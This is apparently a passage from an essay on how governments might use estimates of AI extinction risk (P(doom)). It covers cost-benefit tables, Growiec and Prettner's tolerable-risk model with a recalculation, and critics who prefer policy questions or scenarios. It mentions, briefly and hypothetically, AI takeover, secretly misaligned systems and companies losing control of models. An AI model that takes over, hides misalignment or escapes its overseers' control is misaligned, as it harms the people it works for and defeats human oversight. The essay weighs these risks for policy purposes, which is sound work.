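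The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes the risk seriously without settling on a number. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is right if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points. But the 0.1% is also a guess, and it matters more than P(doom) for deciding whether to fund the mathematicians.

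### When the exact figure matters

Whether a government needs a good estimate depends on what action it is considering. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which an event's expected loss is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. Suppose a government values each of the 8.2 billion people alive at $1 million, ignores future generations, and considers two hypothetical policies.

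| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth doing if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and inspections | $10 billion | 1% | 0.012% |
| A long pause in AI development | $50 trillion | 50% | 1.2% |

The XPT's superforecasters (0.38%) and domain experts (3%) would both support the cheap measure, so the government can go ahead without deciding which group to believe. They would disagree about the pause. It is sensible to use a wide range for P(doom) when deciding on the cheap measure, but the range doesn't help with the pause, because some estimates within it support a pause and others don't.

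If the government also counted trillions of possible future people, almost any risk would justify almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They propose choosing measures that make sense across the range of estimates, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise recommends looking for interventions that work under many plausible conditions. This approach suits measures that are cheap or have other benefits, but it doesn't resolve whether to pause AI development, because no choice about a pause is good at risk estimates of both 0.01% and 30%.

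The share of the risk that a measure removes is also hard to estimate. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that for asteroids we can calculate the risk if nobody acts, then ask how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, since companies already make their systems more controllable to sell them.

### How much risk would be worth taking

Growiec and Prettner avoid estimating P(doom) and ask how much of it a government should accept. In their model, an economy under human control grows by 1.75% a year for ever. If AI takes over, either everyone dies at once, with probability *p*, or the AI serves human interests and the economy grows much faster. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare is indifferent when

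*p* = 1 − (welfare without the takeover / welfare with a benevolent AI in charge)

The answer depends heavily on *θ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At *θ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Above 1, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can break through, and Growiec and Prettner think this is more realistic. The middle column gives their results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the rate at which future welfare counts for less each year. (Their text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

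| *θ* | Highest acceptable risk, as published | If people now consume 50 times the survival minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The published figures for *θ* above 1 are tiny because the model assumes people today already have almost the maximum possible welfare. At *θ* = 1.5, welfare starts at 99.5% of its maximum, so even unlimited growth couldn't justify a 0.5% risk of extinction. The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, but the published results correspond to a starting value of about 47,000, which looks more like an annual income in dollars. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with a starting value of 50.

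The closest XPT figures, which assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, are 1% from superforecasters and 6% from AI experts. At *θ* = 1.5, both are far above the published limit but below the recalculated one, so the recalculation changes the practical conclusion. Growiec and Prettner also warn that their values of *θ* come from studies of how individuals handle risk and spread their spending over time, which may not show how humanity should treat its own survival. A government that uses a tolerable-risk model has to state its values openly, but it still needs an estimate of the risk to compare with the limit.

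### What to ask instead

Some critics object to the conversation that P(doom) produces. Shendruk thinks the number distracts people from what is really happening in AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own estimate is among the highest, dislikes both giving and exchanging such figures. He has said that forcing intuitions into numbers may "do violence to your own mind", and in 2008 he advised that "numbers should come from numbers". He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

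People who discussed his question on LessWrong also found it unclear whose policy it meant, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 10% or to zero. They noted that several modest policies might work better together than a single dramatic one. One safety researcher thought it reasonable to ask for someone's probability of an AI takeover, but he found conditional probabilities most valuable, such as the chance of a bad outcome if AI systems are secretly misaligned and companies take particular precautions. These are more useful to a government than a bare P(doom) because they show how its choices might change the outcome.

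Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI, and argues for scenarios. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden, in which planners at a large maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but failed to ask what kind of machine would supply it. Harford thinks they should have hired a science-fiction writer, since even a perfectly accurate forecast of demand might not have warned them about laptops and games consoles.

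A regulator could learn more from a detailed account of how a company might lose control of its models than from hearing that the risk is 10%. The account might show, for example, that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre at night. But a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, and the regulator can't work out from it how much to spend. Some researchers have therefore proposed combining the two methods by having writers invent detailed catastrophes and insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how damaging each would be.
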